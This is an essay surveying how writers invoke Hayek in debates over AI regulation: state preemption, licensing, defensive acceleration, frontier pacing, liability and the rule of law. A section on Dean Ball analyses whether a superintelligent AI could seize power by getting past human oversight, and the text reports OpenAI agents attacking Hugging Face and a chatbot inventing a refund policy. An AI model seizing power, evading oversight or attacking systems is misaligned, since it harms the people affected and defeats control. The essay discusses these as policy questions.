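Depp thinks everyone in this dispute is asking the wrong question. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, he argues that neither Washington nor the states can know "what AI should become". *Only Markets Can Regulate AI* had made the point in March, arguing that users, business customers and competitors correct AI companies faster than any regulator could.

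Yet the Committee for Justice, where Depp works, defended the federal moratorium. These positions can be consistent, because Congress can stop the states from deciding what AI should become without knowing the answer itself. But it would need some reason to think that the blocked state laws do more harm than good overall, and those laws vary widely. In 2025, states enacted 131 of 1,134 AI bills, on subjects ranging from hiring software to faked images of politicians.

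Those counts come from CCIA, a trade association for technology companies. Its chief economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. Anyone persuaded by Hayek has reason to be wary of the estimate, because it requires predicting how millions of businesses will use a changing technology over a decade.

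The Daily Economy is more openly conflicted about state regulation. It calls the states "laboratories of democracy" and their disagreements "federalism working as intended". Later it asks Congress to stop states from restricting the training or use of AI, without giving federal agencies new powers, which would end that experimentation. The essay also warns that uniformity is dangerous when officials don't know what they don't know, but a nationwide ban on state restrictions would also be uniform.

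Hayek's 1939 essay on federations, which the Foundation for Economic Education has reprinted as *The Economic Conditions of Interstate Federalism* (2017), could have helped The Daily Economy's case. He argued that once goods, people and money move freely between states, no state can prop up the price of its own products, because cheaper ones will come in from elsewhere. He thought the federal government mostly could not do this either, because people in a large and varied union would not agree on whom to help. He doubted, for example, that a Swedish worker would pay more for oranges to support growers in California. Some powers would therefore belong to neither level of government, which is what The Daily Economy advocates for AI. *The Value of Federalism*, an extract from Hayek's later work, adds that the framers of the American constitution wanted to curb their state legislatures as well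 as strengthen the union.

But the powers he had in mind were mainly those that protect local producers from competition. He wrote that states could "of course" control the quality of goods and how they were made, but that fear of putting their own industries at a disadvantage would hold them back. In *The Road to Serfdom* he later praised local self-government and hoped that a federation would leave desirable local planning to the people best qualified for it.

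Hayek's case for competition as a discovery procedure also supports letting states set their own rules. If nobody knows the right rule, several governments trying different rules will learn more than one government that guesses. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, makes this argument about charging stations for electric cars. California splits the work between utilities and private firms, Texas generally keeps utilities out, and Florida let utilities build networks and then reversed that policy in 2024. It calls this variation "itself a source of knowledge" for other states. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Fiefia defends state AI laws in the same way and objects to even a short freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

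Neil Chilson, who supports preemption, replies that a state law is an experiment only if its effects stay within the state. "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment," he told Nicastro (2025), in *Strangling AI, One State at a Time*. Thierer makes the same complaint about large states whose rules companies follow everywhere. Hayek's 1939 essay offers little help here, because he expected harm to local industry to discourage states from passing bad laws. A California law that covers every model sold in California burdens a Texas developer as much as a Californian one, so California gains less by repealing it.

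How much this spillover matters depends on what a state is trying to learn. If one state requires incident reports and another does not, people can compare the costs and see whether anybody uses the reports, and the spillover is only some extra paperwork. But people cannot learn whether a rule prevents a catastrophe by comparing states, because a dangerous model released from one state can do harm in all of them. Fiefia accepts this, and would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states.

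Some of these writers would rather rely on courts. In *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, John Chisholm describes thousands of judges deciding real disputes as a form of "distributed, on-the-ground discovery". He cites a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada responsible in 2024 for a refund policy its chatbot had invented. He allows for a narrow new statute where existing law cannot reach a specific danger. Relying on courts is a very Hayekian way to make law, but it is hard to reconcile with the demand for a single national rule. Negligence in the United States is mostly a matter of state law, so the courts of fifty states could reach different answers.

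### Governments that direct or promote AI

Some free-market writers argue that if officials know too little to restrain AI, they also know too little to steer it. Besides attacking the Sanders bill, Depp has argued that markets should coordinate the power stations, transmission lines and worker training that AI requires, without government mandates. In June 2026 Mises Wire, from the Mises Institute, criticised China's government for trying to manage AI's effects on employment, arguing that politicians notice the worker who loses a job but not the jobs that would appear later. The Austrian critic of the UN also objected to American defence agencies funding early research on neural networks and buying AI tools for surveillance.

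An Econlib article cites Hayek's 1945 essay in reply to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wants governments involved in AI because he does not trust competition alone to protect the public. The article concludes that "the state should leave AI alone". Taken literally, that rules out subsidies and public ownership as well as safety rules.

Others apply the argument selectively. Law & Liberty warns against government-led innovation but praises the American military for using AI to watch for hazards to shipping in the Red Sea, and expects further gains on the battlefield. Andreessen also accepts national defence as a job for the state. This is a large exception, because a government that buys AI for its armed forces influences what companies build.

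In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to use that influence. Its contract with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", and when Anthropic refused, it labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *The Knowledge Problem and AI Governance* (2026) applies Hayek's 1945 essay to this conflict. The essay fits well in one respect, because the Pentagon knows its missions, Anthropic knows how its models fail, and neither can easily pass on everything it knows. In Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, the interviewer, Yascha Mounk, says that it would have been quite normal for the Pentagon to find another supplier, but that governments usually keep the supply-chain-risk label for companies under Chinese state control.

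Public ownership also has some support on the right. In June 2026, according to Ma (2026), Trump hinted that he liked the idea of government stakes in leading AI companies. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned against it but admitted that the Sanders plan appealed even to conservatives.

That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, cite this as a reason to create an expert agency with clear legal powers. A reader who shares the preference in *AI Regulation* for stable rules over official discretion would also object to what happened in June, but would be unlikely to want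 the agency.

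## Writers who share the premises but accept some safety policy

Someone who prefers stable rules to official discretion may still want many rules. Virginia Postrel, who edited the libertarian magazine *Reason* for most of the 1990s, built a political outlook on that idea in *The Future & Its Enemies* (1998). Thierer recommended the book to Helen Toner.

Postrel sorts people by their attitude to an open future instead of by left and right. Supporters of stasis want a controlled society that changes only with a central authority's permission, while supporters of dynamism want to follow experiments and competition wherever they lead. Those who favour stasis include unlikely allies such as the nationalist Pat Buchanan and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who both opposed free trade. Some long for the past, while technocrats welcome growth as long as experts can predict and manage it.

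Dynamism draws openly on Hayek. Doucet, in *Dynamists vs. Stasists*, quotes Postrel, who lists spontaneous order and "the limits of centralized knowledge" among the things dynamists believe in. Kiesling, in Knowledge Problem's *Progress and Its Enemies*, traces the view of progress in Postrel's book to Hayek's idea of dispersed knowledge.

But dynamism in Postrel's sense operates "under predictable rules". An extract in Reason lists what good rules do:

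- let people act on their own knowledge;
- apply to simple, general units that people can combine in many ways;
- allow lasting commitments that others can understand and enforce;
- protect criticism, competition and feedback;
- provide a framework in which people can set up narrower rules of their own, including rival ones.

Contract law does well on this list because it lets strangers rely on each other's promises without dictating what those promises are, whereas a law that fixed the recipe for bread would do badly. Andreessen's manifesto has no comparable way to distinguish between regulations.

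### Toner on dynamism and AI

Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, applied Postrel's contrast between dynamism and stasis to AI in May 2025. She thinks critics are wrong to call AI safety advocates anti-technology or afraid of risk, since the ones she knows are early adopters who like long-shot bets. She objects instead that some of their proposals are stasist.

Toner's most extreme example is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which bayeslord said helped prompt e/acc. The paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that might contain a black one, an invention that destroys civilisation. A general defence against black balls would need constant global surveillance. Toner says it is probably her least favourite paper on existential risk. She suspects that many dangerous inventions are grey, meaning that their harm depends on the society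 around them, and she objects to policies that would do damage if no black ball exists. She thinks humanity is probably finished anyway if a pure black ball does exist.

She finds the same tendency in the assumption that fewer leading AI projects make everyone safer, and in attempts to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. She also criticises the 2023 push to license the training of the most capable models. That August she helped run two workshops on how licensing could work, and the organisers concluded that it was not feasible, at least at the time. The habit of asking for a "theory of victory" worries her too, because it encourages people to push towards one final state, usually one in which a single project wins.

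Unlike the accelerationists, Toner thinks AI could itself end dynamism. She counts human agency as part of dynamism, so she would not call an economy dynamic if AI systems invented and traded while people were dead or powerless, even if it were very active. The e/acc founders have no particular allegiance to biological life, so they have less reason to object to such an economy. Toner therefore wants to prevent catastrophes, but she would consider it a failure to do so by giving enormous power to a few people.

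Toner thinks a dynamist can support measures such as transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a market in independent audits. If a laboratory publishes how its models fail, hospitals, insurers and competitors can each decide how to respond, which is what Postrel means by letting people act on their own knowledge. Toner also values open models because many people can test them, though she wants some "precautionary friction" before anyone releases the most capable ones. She says she does not have full solutions.

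An accelerationist can answer, as Andreessen does about licensing, that even mild duties favour large companies. *La paradoja de frenar la IA*, a column in El Espectador, credits David Sacks with the same objection. Exempting small developers would largely answer it. Kiesling's objection is harder to answer, because she shares Postrel's outlook and still concludes that regulating to control technological change tends to stifle innovation. Much also depends on what the auditor can do after a bad audit. If the auditor can only publish the result, customers remain free to judge it, but an auditor who can stop a release is in effect a licensing board. Toner does not say which kind of auditor she has in mind.

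### Howard's case against licensing

Toner mentions Jeremy Howard as someone who takes powerful AI seriously but fears centralised power more than a misaligned superintelligence. His essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) had attacked licensing in July 2023, when the proposal was still popular. It responded to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that called for official standards on how companies develop and release the most capable models.

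Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. He concludes that a law requiring safe models would keep the full model from the public, who would get only a restricted service. The developer's own staff would keep the full version and could use it to build the next one faster than anybody else. Outsiders who wanted to compete would have to spend about $100 million (his 2023 figure) training their own model, or obtain a copy through theft, bribery or blackmail, so only the rich and the unscrupulous would have the full technology.

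Andreessen also says that licensing helps large companies, but his worry is monopolies. Howard thinks such companies could become more powerful than any state, and the difference in power could destroy society. He doesn't think the market alone would prevent this, since companies with more data build better models, which attract more users and so more data.

He therefore accepts several kinds of regulation. He supports the part of the EU's AI Act that covers high-risk uses, such as medicine, and wants the people most responsible for a harm to be liable for it. He thinks anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure should have to disclose it, and that some connections should require safety checks and audits beforehand. He writes that people will not truly understand the effects of advanced AI until they create it, which is close to Hayek's view of discovery.

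Howard's distinction between developing a model and using it doesn't match Hayek's distinction between scientific and local knowledge well, because a model's dangerous abilities are mostly a scientific matter and its particular uses a local one. An accelerationist could object that Howard asks the regulator to judge thousands of uses, which it can't do, instead of the model's abilities, which it might be able to judge. This objection mostly doesn't apply to liability, because a court looks at one case at a time after the facts have come out.

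Howard also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* recounts how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still working with them internally. That attack makes Howard's claim harder to believe. He could reply that running an agent counts as using it, but then rules on use would have to apply inside the laboratory, where he did not want regulators.

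### Buterin and defensive technology

Four months after Howard, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, published *My techno-optimism*, a 10,000-word essay that Fortune (2023) describes as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agrees that most technology has made people better off and that delay can lead to many deaths, but he thinks AI is unusually likely to be an exception.

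Buterin's alternative is d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, and also for decentralised or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that is hard to break into. He argues that this supports freedom, because people who can easily protect themselves have less need of a powerful authority to keep them safe. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent and decentralised.

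According to Unchained, Buterin complained that both sides have too many plans that give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power". His complaint covers companies as well as governments. ForkLog reports that he worried about unscrupulous politicians gaining control of centralised AI, and that he also pointed to OpenAI, which then had about 500 staff and served more than 100 million people. He called a superintelligence that stays obedient to humans "an incredibly unstable balance". On that view, competition between AI companies would not be enough protection.

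In January 2025 Buterin favoured liability for AI, mainly for users but also for the companies that deploy and develop it. If that proved too weak, he would support a "soft pause", a way to cut the world's supply of industrial-scale computing by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The chips would need weekly authorisation from several international bodies. Each authorisation would work for all the chips or none, so that no government could stop its rivals and carry on itself.

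The soft pause is much more drastic than anything Toner supports, yet whoever ran it would need to know very little about the economy, because they would not have to decide which companies deserved chips or what anyone should build. They would still have to recognise an emergency, and others would have to trust them with a switch that could halt a large industry.

Accelerationists can use Hayek more effectively against the "defensive" part of d/acc. Someone has to decide which technologies are defensive, often before anybody knows what they can do. El Espectador's columnist notes that an AI that can find a software flaw can exploit it or help repair it first, and that a model capable in biology can raise or lower the risk of disease. Toner likes defensive acceleration but says she can't easily match it to Postrel's rules, perhaps because of this problem.

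Buterin would answer that many separate funders can make these choices, and their mistakes will differ. That addresses the objection to central planning, but he and e/acc would still disagree about incentives. Bayeslord expected defenders to adapt by themselves if capable models spread early. But the market pays too little for some defences. An office that cleans its air, for example, also protects its employees' families and everyone they meet on the train, who don't pay for the filters.

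### Ball on the limits of superintelligence

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, applies Hayek's argument to AI itself. His 2026 essay *2023*, named for the year in which he formed his views, explains why he is "not a doomer". He expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves within about ten years, but he doubts that such a machine could take over the world, because intelligence is different from knowledge.

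Ball defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data. He thinks an astoundingly intelligent child raised by Aristotle would not invent all of modern science, because most interesting facts don't follow from first principles. He then imagines a dry planet about to get rain. A superintelligence with a perfect map could not predict exactly where every river and lake would be in 50 years, because no calculation could locate them faster than the rain forms them. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. Ball thinks it often applies to complex systems, including economies, so even a superintelligence would have to run experiments and wait for the results.

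Ball notes that much of the knowledge at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is secret, and that some of it exists only in the way employees work together, so no single employee could write it down. He calls this a restatement of Hayek's knowledge problem. An AI that wanted to seize power would need such knowledge, along with capital, success in systems it could not predict, and a way past many procedures that involve human oversight. Ball thinks these requirements together would stop it even if nobody had built in any safeguards.

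The argument depends heavily on how hard each step is. If an AI had a 30 per cent chance of getting past each of Ball's four obstacles, and the chances were independent, it would get past all four less than 1 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent each, it would succeed about 41 per cent of the time. Even at 30 per cent each, a hundred independent attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success.

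A reader who commented on Ball's essay objected that predicting every river is much harder than taking over the world. In the scenario *AI 2027*, for example, the AI relies on ordinary politicking, factory building and biological weapons. The objection is strong because, although Hayek's man on the spot has an advantage over a distant planner, AI systems that do most of the world's work would also be on the spot.

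Ball opposes pauses and bans mainly because of this forecast. He writes that if he thought an AI could go overnight from today's knowledge to fully working molecular machines, he would support banning its development. Evidence that AI could advance that fast would therefore change his mind, but it would not affect Thierer's argument about whose values should prevail.

He also disagrees with "anti-doomers" who dismiss nearly every unfamiliar risk, especially one that might give developers a duty to act. He expects criminals and others to misuse AI in possibly catastrophic ways, and thinks "a technocratic regime of some kind" could deal with that. For now, his only proposal on employment is to develop better ways of measuring AI's effects. In an interview with Wiblin, he called the use of AI in bioweapons research "a real threat model, obviously" and worried about the power of AI companies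 worth $50 trillion. He also said that a democratic government is meant to react to the public rather than act before it.

Ball opposes letting the government decide what counts as alignment. Like Dale and Saad, he separates the technical problem from the choice of values. Because choosing values requires developers to make moral and political judgments, he regards alignment as expression that the First Amendment protects, though he does not say the same of building data centres. He also expects the market to reward alignment, since customers won't give important work to a model whose judgment they distrust. But he admits that nobody knows how well present methods will work on much more capable systems. A rule against models helping people make pathogens is a difficult case for him, because it protects the public but also requires developers to give their models a particular value.

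Accelerationists could use Ball's own argument to challenge his worry about weapons. Laboratory skill is also partly unwritten, so a novice with a chatbot may fail for the same reason that an AI cannot easily copy TSMC. This objection is reasonable for novices, but a trained biologist already has the skill and may lack only the knowledge that a model can supply.

Others deny that AI will become powerful enough for irreversible harm to be a serious concern. The newsletter From the New World attacks *AI 2027* by appealing to S-curves, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens. Many innovations have followed such curves, but the shape doesn't determine how high the curve rises before flattening, and an AI that stopped improving well above human ability could still be dangerous.

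### Rao and the case for pacing

In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), Venkatesh Rao, who writes about technology and organisations, gives people who want to go fast a reason to slow down. He frames the case in terms of speed with the subtitle "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", which adapts a saying popular among soldiers, that slow is smooth and smooth is fast. Neither the title nor the subtitle refers to Hayek. The essay came out on 13 September, the same month Amodei called for a slowdown and weeks after the employees' letter on pacing.

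Rao had not joined the usual advocates of AI safety. Four days after the essay, he published *EA Safety*, subtitled "EA promises to solve AI Safety. Now we have two problems." EA is effective altruism, the movement behind much early work on AI risk. In October, Rao compared the panic about AI to the anxiety that accompanied early capitalism.

The slogan is true if haste causes delays longer than the time it saves. Suppose a company can build a system in four years by rushing, with a 50 per cent chance of an accident that leads governments to stop the work for five years. Rushing then takes 6.5 years on average. If working carefully takes five years and cuts the chance of an accident to 10 per cent, the average is 5.5 years. But if the stoppage would last only one year, rushing is faster, with an average of 4.5 years compared with 5.1.

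Nuclear power is a useful comparison, because Andreessen and Thierer both blame its decline on bad ideas and regulation. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did much to build public support for that regulation. The case for pacing depends only on the public demanding harsh laws after a disaster, so it holds even if extinction is impossible.

An essay on Noahpinion divides the employees' letter into three claims: that AI companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. The essay warns against taking a slowdown lightly. Building the option is a smaller commitment than using it, so someone who doubts that automation is close could still support building it.

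Hayek's argument has more force against pacing than against incident reports, because regulators cannot limit the speed of AI development without measuring it. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. The New Indian Express compares AI with missiles, which satellites can count, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside exactly like one answering questions about recipes. Inspectors inside the laboratories would see more, but they would still need to agree on what to count.

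Some supporters of pacing accept that it involves central direction. Zvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that keeping control of AI means "some group of people collectively choosing" parts of humanity's path. He grants that there are reasons to worry about this and wants people to work out the best way to do it. An accelerationist will regard that as an admission of what Hayek warned against. Zvi accepts it because he thinks survival may depend on it, which was not at stake in Hayek's example of the tin market.

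The other accelerationist answer is that regulation delays benefits. According to ChinaTalk, the debate over Sacks's reply to Amodei centered on whether product liability would be enough, and on how many cancer cures an eighteen-month pause would delay. El Espectador's columnist adds that harm from AI makes headlines, while nobody counts a drug that arrives three years late as a harm caused by regulation. He thinks it is sometimes prudent to keep advancing, but that the risks of cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse justify testing models before their release.

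## Which of Hayek's claims are cited and which are left out

Hayek published for about sixty years, and writers on AI use only a small part of his work. The table below shows how seven texts, or groups of texts, treat six of his claims. The first three are arguments against planning: the knowledge problem, competition as a discovery procedure, and the limits of design, which covers both the pretence of knowledge and the fatal conceit. The other three concern what governments can do well: consult experts on scientific questions, make safety rules that leave competition intact, and act under rules fixed in advance rather than at their discretion. A claim is "named" if the text credits it to Hayek, "restated" if the text makes much the same point without crediting him, and "absent" if the text's main argument does not use it.

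| Text | Knowledge problem | Discovery | Limits of design | Experts on science | Safety rules | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jezos and bayeslord's *Notes*, 2022 | Restated | Restated | Restated | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Howard, 2023 | Absent | Restated | Absent | Absent | Restated | Absent |
| Andreessen's manifesto, 2023 | Named | Restated | Restated | Absent | Absent | Absent |
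| Toner, 2025 | Restated | Restated | Restated | Absent | Restated | Restated |
| Thierer's House testimony, 2025 | Restated | Absent | Absent | Restated | Restated | Absent |
| Five free-market policy essays | Named | Named | Named | Absent | Absent | Restated |
| Thierer in City Journal, 2026 | Named | Absent | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The texts that name Hayek use him against planning, while his claims that leave room for government appear mainly in texts that do not credit him. In 2025, Thierer wanted federal specialists to oversee frontier models and was willing to consider rules that passed a cost-benefit test. Hayek had written in support of similar ideas, but Thierer uses neither of those arguments in his 2026 essay, even though its title names Hayek.

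### Experts on scientific questions

Early in the 1945 essay, before he mentions shippers or tin, Hayek concedes that "a body of suitably chosen experts" may be better placed than anyone else to command the best scientific knowledge (Econlib's copy). He adds that this only shifts the difficulty to choosing the experts, and that even if someone could choose them well, that would solve only a small part of the wider problem.

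In *F.A. Hayek*, Etienne reposted Hayek's essay under a subtitle that calls central planning "Doomed to Fail Even in the Age of Technocracy and AI". His introduction retells the tin example and argues that brilliant experts cannot help, because the difficulty is where knowledge is, not how much of it there is. He leaves out Hayek's concession, which appears a few paragraphs further down in the essay and is easy to miss. He also calls central planning impossible, whereas Hayek asked which system was likely to be "more efficient".

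If Hayek was right about experts, the knowledge problem applies to only part of what people need to know about AI risk. Whether a model can break into computers that run outdated software is a scientific question, and competent testers in London and San Francisco should get the same answer. How much damage the model could do to a particular hospital is a local question, because it depends on how many of the hospital's machines still run that software, which the hospital's technician knows and a national agency does not. An agency could therefore test the model well without being able to tell every hospital how to defend itself.

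Accelerationists have two good replies. First, Hayek wrote that experts may command the best knowledge available, but that knowledge can still be poor, and the science of testing AI models is young. Second, his worry about selecting the experts is more serious for AI than for a field like bridge building, because many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that build them. An agency therefore has to choose between people with a stake in the industry and outsiders who have seen less. Neither reply shows that the man on the spot knows more about a model's dangerous abilities than the experts do. The hospital technician is no better placed than an official to find out what a model can do, and is probably worse placed.

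### Poisons, smoke and laissez-faire

In the third chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek explains which kinds of regulation competition can survive. He rules out controls on prices and quantities, because prices then stop reflecting changes in circumstances and people can no longer rely on them. But he considers some limits on methods of production "fully compatible with the preservation of competition", including bans on certain poisonous substances, special precautions in their use, limits on working hours and sanitary requirements. These raise costs, but he thought they might be well worth it.

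Suppose a pot of glaze costs £10 to make with lead and £12 without it. If the law bans lead in every pottery, the price rises to about £12, and buyers learn correctly that safe glaze uses more resources. If the law also holds the price at £10, potteries stop making the glaze. The price control, unlike the ban, leaves buyers unable to tell from the price how scarce the glaze is.

In 2023, Acemoglu spelled out the premise that rules on releasing new products can hamper an economy's adaptation in the same way as price controls. Hayek distinguished the two, provided that the restrictions "affect all potential producers equally" and are not used to control prices or quantities indirectly. Once a rule meets those conditions, he wrote, the only question is whether its benefits outweigh its social costs. That is Thierer's cost-benefit test, although Hayek did not say how to measure either.

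Hayek's condition of equal treatment is hard to reconcile with exempting small companies, a popular compromise among people who worry that regulation favours large ones. The Utah bill of 2026 took a similar approach by putting its heaviest duties on large developers. A strict reader of Hayek would object that two companies could then build the same model under different rules. The FRONTIER Act fits his condition better because it covers anybody who trains a model using more than a set amount of computing.

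A ban on releasing a model is harder to classify, because it applies to a product and sets the quantity sold at zero. Hayek wanted everyone to be free to make and sell anything "that may be produced or sold at all". The quoted phrase implies that the law forbids some goods altogether, but he does not explain how to decide which.

Later in the chapter, Hayek discusses harms that prices don't reflect. He argues that private property and competition work well only if an owner gains from all the useful services of his property and "suffers for all the damages caused to others by its use". His examples of cases where this condition fails are deforestation, some methods of farming, and the smoke and noise of factories. In such cases, he writes, people have to find "some substitute for the regulation by the price mechanism", and he accepts direct regulation by an authority.

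If a gang pays for an AI model and uses it to attack a hospital, the hospital is in the same position as the factory's neighbours. Suppose a safeguard would cost the developer $3 million and prevent an average of $8 million in damage to outsiders, of which the developer would expect to pay $1 million. Leaving the safeguard out saves the developer $2 million but makes everyone taken together $5 million worse off. The market's advantage in gathering knowledge won't correct this, because the developer may already know about the damage.

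Hayek turned to regulation only where owners could not effectively be made to pay for the damage their property caused. That supports trying liability first, which Howard also favours. But a company worth $1 billion can lose no more than that in court, even if its model does $50 billion of damage, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the largest accidents. Hayek added that the need to regulate smoke does not prove that governments should suppress competition where it can be made to work.

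Hayek also expected the state to do more than prevent physical harm. He argued that competition needs money, markets and "channels of information", some of which private enterprise can never adequately provide. He called preventing fraud and deception, including the exploitation of ignorance, a great task that legislators had by no means finished. AI incident reporting could count as a channel of information, since a hospital cannot prepare for a kind of failure that only the developer knows about.

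In 1944, Hayek asked his readers not to confuse his opposition to planning with "a dogmatic laissez-faire attitude". He wrote, "In no system that could be rationally defended would the state just do nothing." The Econlib article that cites his 1945 essay to argue against Yoshua Bengio concludes that the state should leave AI alone, which is hard to reconcile with these earlier statements.

The same chapter offers less support for state ownership of part of the AI industry. Hayek rejected a middle way between competition and central direction. He argued that competition is compatible with some regulation, but that a mixture of competition and planning works worse than either alone. He accepted "planning for competition" and opposed "planning against competition". He would probably have considered a public fund that votes as a shareholder in both OpenAI and Anthropic to be planning against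 competition.

### The gardener and the physical sciences

Two sentences before the passage from the Nobel lecture that Thierer quotes in City Journal, Hayek says that people should use what knowledge they can get "to cultivate a growth by providing the appropriate environment", as a gardener does for plants, rather than shape the results directly, as a craftsman does. Hayek is describing how policymakers should act on incomplete knowledge, and his comparison implies that they should do something, since a garden needs tending.

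Hayek's example of a ball game, from earlier in the lecture, clarifies this advice. To predict the result of a game between equally skilled players, one would need to know the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment, and nobody can find all that out. But anyone who knows the rules can say what kinds of action to expect, and the people who write the rules don't need to predict the score. Similarly, legislators can require developers to report serious incidents without knowing which company will have one. To hold AI progress to half its present speed, they would need something closer to a prediction of the outcome.

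In the other sentence, Hayek warns that the "exuberant feeling of ever growing power" produced by the advance of the physical sciences tempts people, "dizzy with success", to subject their human environment as well as their natural one to human will. He calls "dizzy with success" a characteristic phrase of early communism, and Stalin had used it as the title of a 1930 article on collective farms. The lecture only partly supports applying this warning to Andreessen, who calls AI a universal problem solver, because Hayek feared power over other people.

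Hayek wrote that in the physical sciences "there may be little objection to trying to do the impossible", since overconfident people's experiments may produce new insights. An accelerationist could quote that line in support of AI development, but it applies more clearly to training a new kind of model than to releasing one to a billion people, because the release will change their work and habits before anybody understands how.

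Some of Hayek's admirers do quote the warning about physical science. *Hayek 50 Years On* (2024), a collection from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, quotes it and then gives modern examples of the misuse of science. The quotation starts just after the sentence about the gardener and omits the phrase "dizzy with success".

### From garden to swarm to factory

In The Ideas Letter's *Garden, Swarm, Factory*, the historian Quinn Slobodian explains technologists' loss of interest in the gardener as part of a succession of metaphors for society. Hayek and his allies pictured society as a garden, in which the government looks after the conditions for growth. In the 1990s people in Silicon Valley came to prefer the swarm, which organises itself without anyone tending it. Slobodian reads a 2013 talk by Balaji Srinivasan, whose network states the e/acc founders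 praise, as turning the swarm against the government, universities and newspapers of the East Coast. More recently, Slobodian argues, founders such as Elon Musk have begun to treat society as a factory, where one person is in control and engineers remove anything unpredictable.

Slobodian says Hayek always insisted on a "thin layer of rules" that people design deliberately, and that libertarians on the "tech-accelerationist fringe" often saw him as a sellout who served the welfare state. If that is right, at least some accelerationists ignored Hayek's passages on regulation because they disliked them. But Slobodian identifies no one who saw Hayek this way, and the description does not fit Andreessen, who named Hayek a patron saint.

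Slobodian also gives the wrong source for his main quotation. He says Hayek's Nobel speech praised cultivation as a farmer or gardener practises it, "where he knows and can control only some of the determining circumstances". The lecture mentions the gardener but does not include that sentence, which appears to come from *Degrees of Explanation* (1955), an essay on scientific method. The mistake does little harm to his argument, and the earlier date may even help it, because it would mean Hayek used the comparison for almost twenty years. The older sentence is also more explicit about politics, since it says a wise legislator will probably try to cultivate the forces of society instead of controlling them.

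Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, disputes most of this history in The Ideas Letter's *The Race That Never Ends*. He argues that Hayek never gave up self-organisation for gardening, because Hayek thought society needs a gardener instead of a planner precisely because it organises itself. Morozov also objects to Slobodian's picture of a gardener who prunes for the best result. He quotes the economist Stefan Kolev, who compares Hayek's state to an English garden, where the gardener lays out the beds and leaves the plants to grow. Under this comparison, the state could set a rule on dangerous uses of AI but could not issue a list of approved model designs.

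Morozov is more convincing on factories. Hayek counted firms as designed orders and never objected to planning inside them, so Musk can control a Tesla factory as tightly as he likes without departing from Hayek. Morozov adds that hardly anyone in Silicon Valley talks about society as a factory, and that Peter Thiel, one of Slobodian's main examples, often warns against monoculture, a metaphor from gardening rather than manufacturing.

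Morozov thinks the metaphor that lasted is the race between civilisations, and cites Thiel's talk of a "serious A.I. race" with China. Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* supports his view, since it ends by calling for the West to win. Hayek also compared competition to a race, but in his 1968 lecture people hold races because they do not know who will win, whereas Thiel and Andreessen have already decided who must. A government determined to win will want to choose the runners and the route, which brings it closer to the planning Hayek opposed.

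### Rules fixed beforehand

Other neglected passages help the opponents of AI regulation. The most useful is in the sixth chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where Hayek defines the rule of law as government being "bound by rules fixed and announced beforehand" in all its actions. He objects to officials deciding each case as they think best, however able they are. *AI Regulation* comes close to this point when it favors stable rules, but Andreessen's manifesto and Thierer's City Journal essay make little use of it.

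Hayek's principle is a strong objection to licensing that depends on officials' judgment, but a much weaker one to licensing based on published tests. Suppose a law forbids anyone to release a large model until an agency is satisfied that it is safe. A company could spend $100 million on training before it learned what would satisfy the officials, and they could treat its competitor differently. If the law instead grants a licence to anyone whose model passes a published set of tests, the company might still fail, but it can find out in advance what it has to do.

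Supporters of licensing may find the second law hard to write, because nobody yet knows which tests would show that a much more capable model is safe. The usual solution is to let the agency decide as it learns more, but this is the discretion Hayek disliked. So the uncertainty that makes people want a licence also makes it hard to design one he would have accepted. Supporters could answer that he wanted a "continuously adjusted" legal framework, and that an agency could publish new tests every year with fair notice. But the field changes from month to month, so the tests would often be out of date.

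Makovi argues in *The Freedom of the Prices* that the rule of law, as Hayek understood it, is relevant to modern command-and-control regulation and is related to Hayek's 1945 argument about prices. A fixed licensing rule lets a manufacturer plan without knowing what an official is thinking, just as a price lets him plan without knowing why tin is scarce. If he has to guess the official's opinion, he will spend more time waiting to see the official and make less use of his own knowledge.

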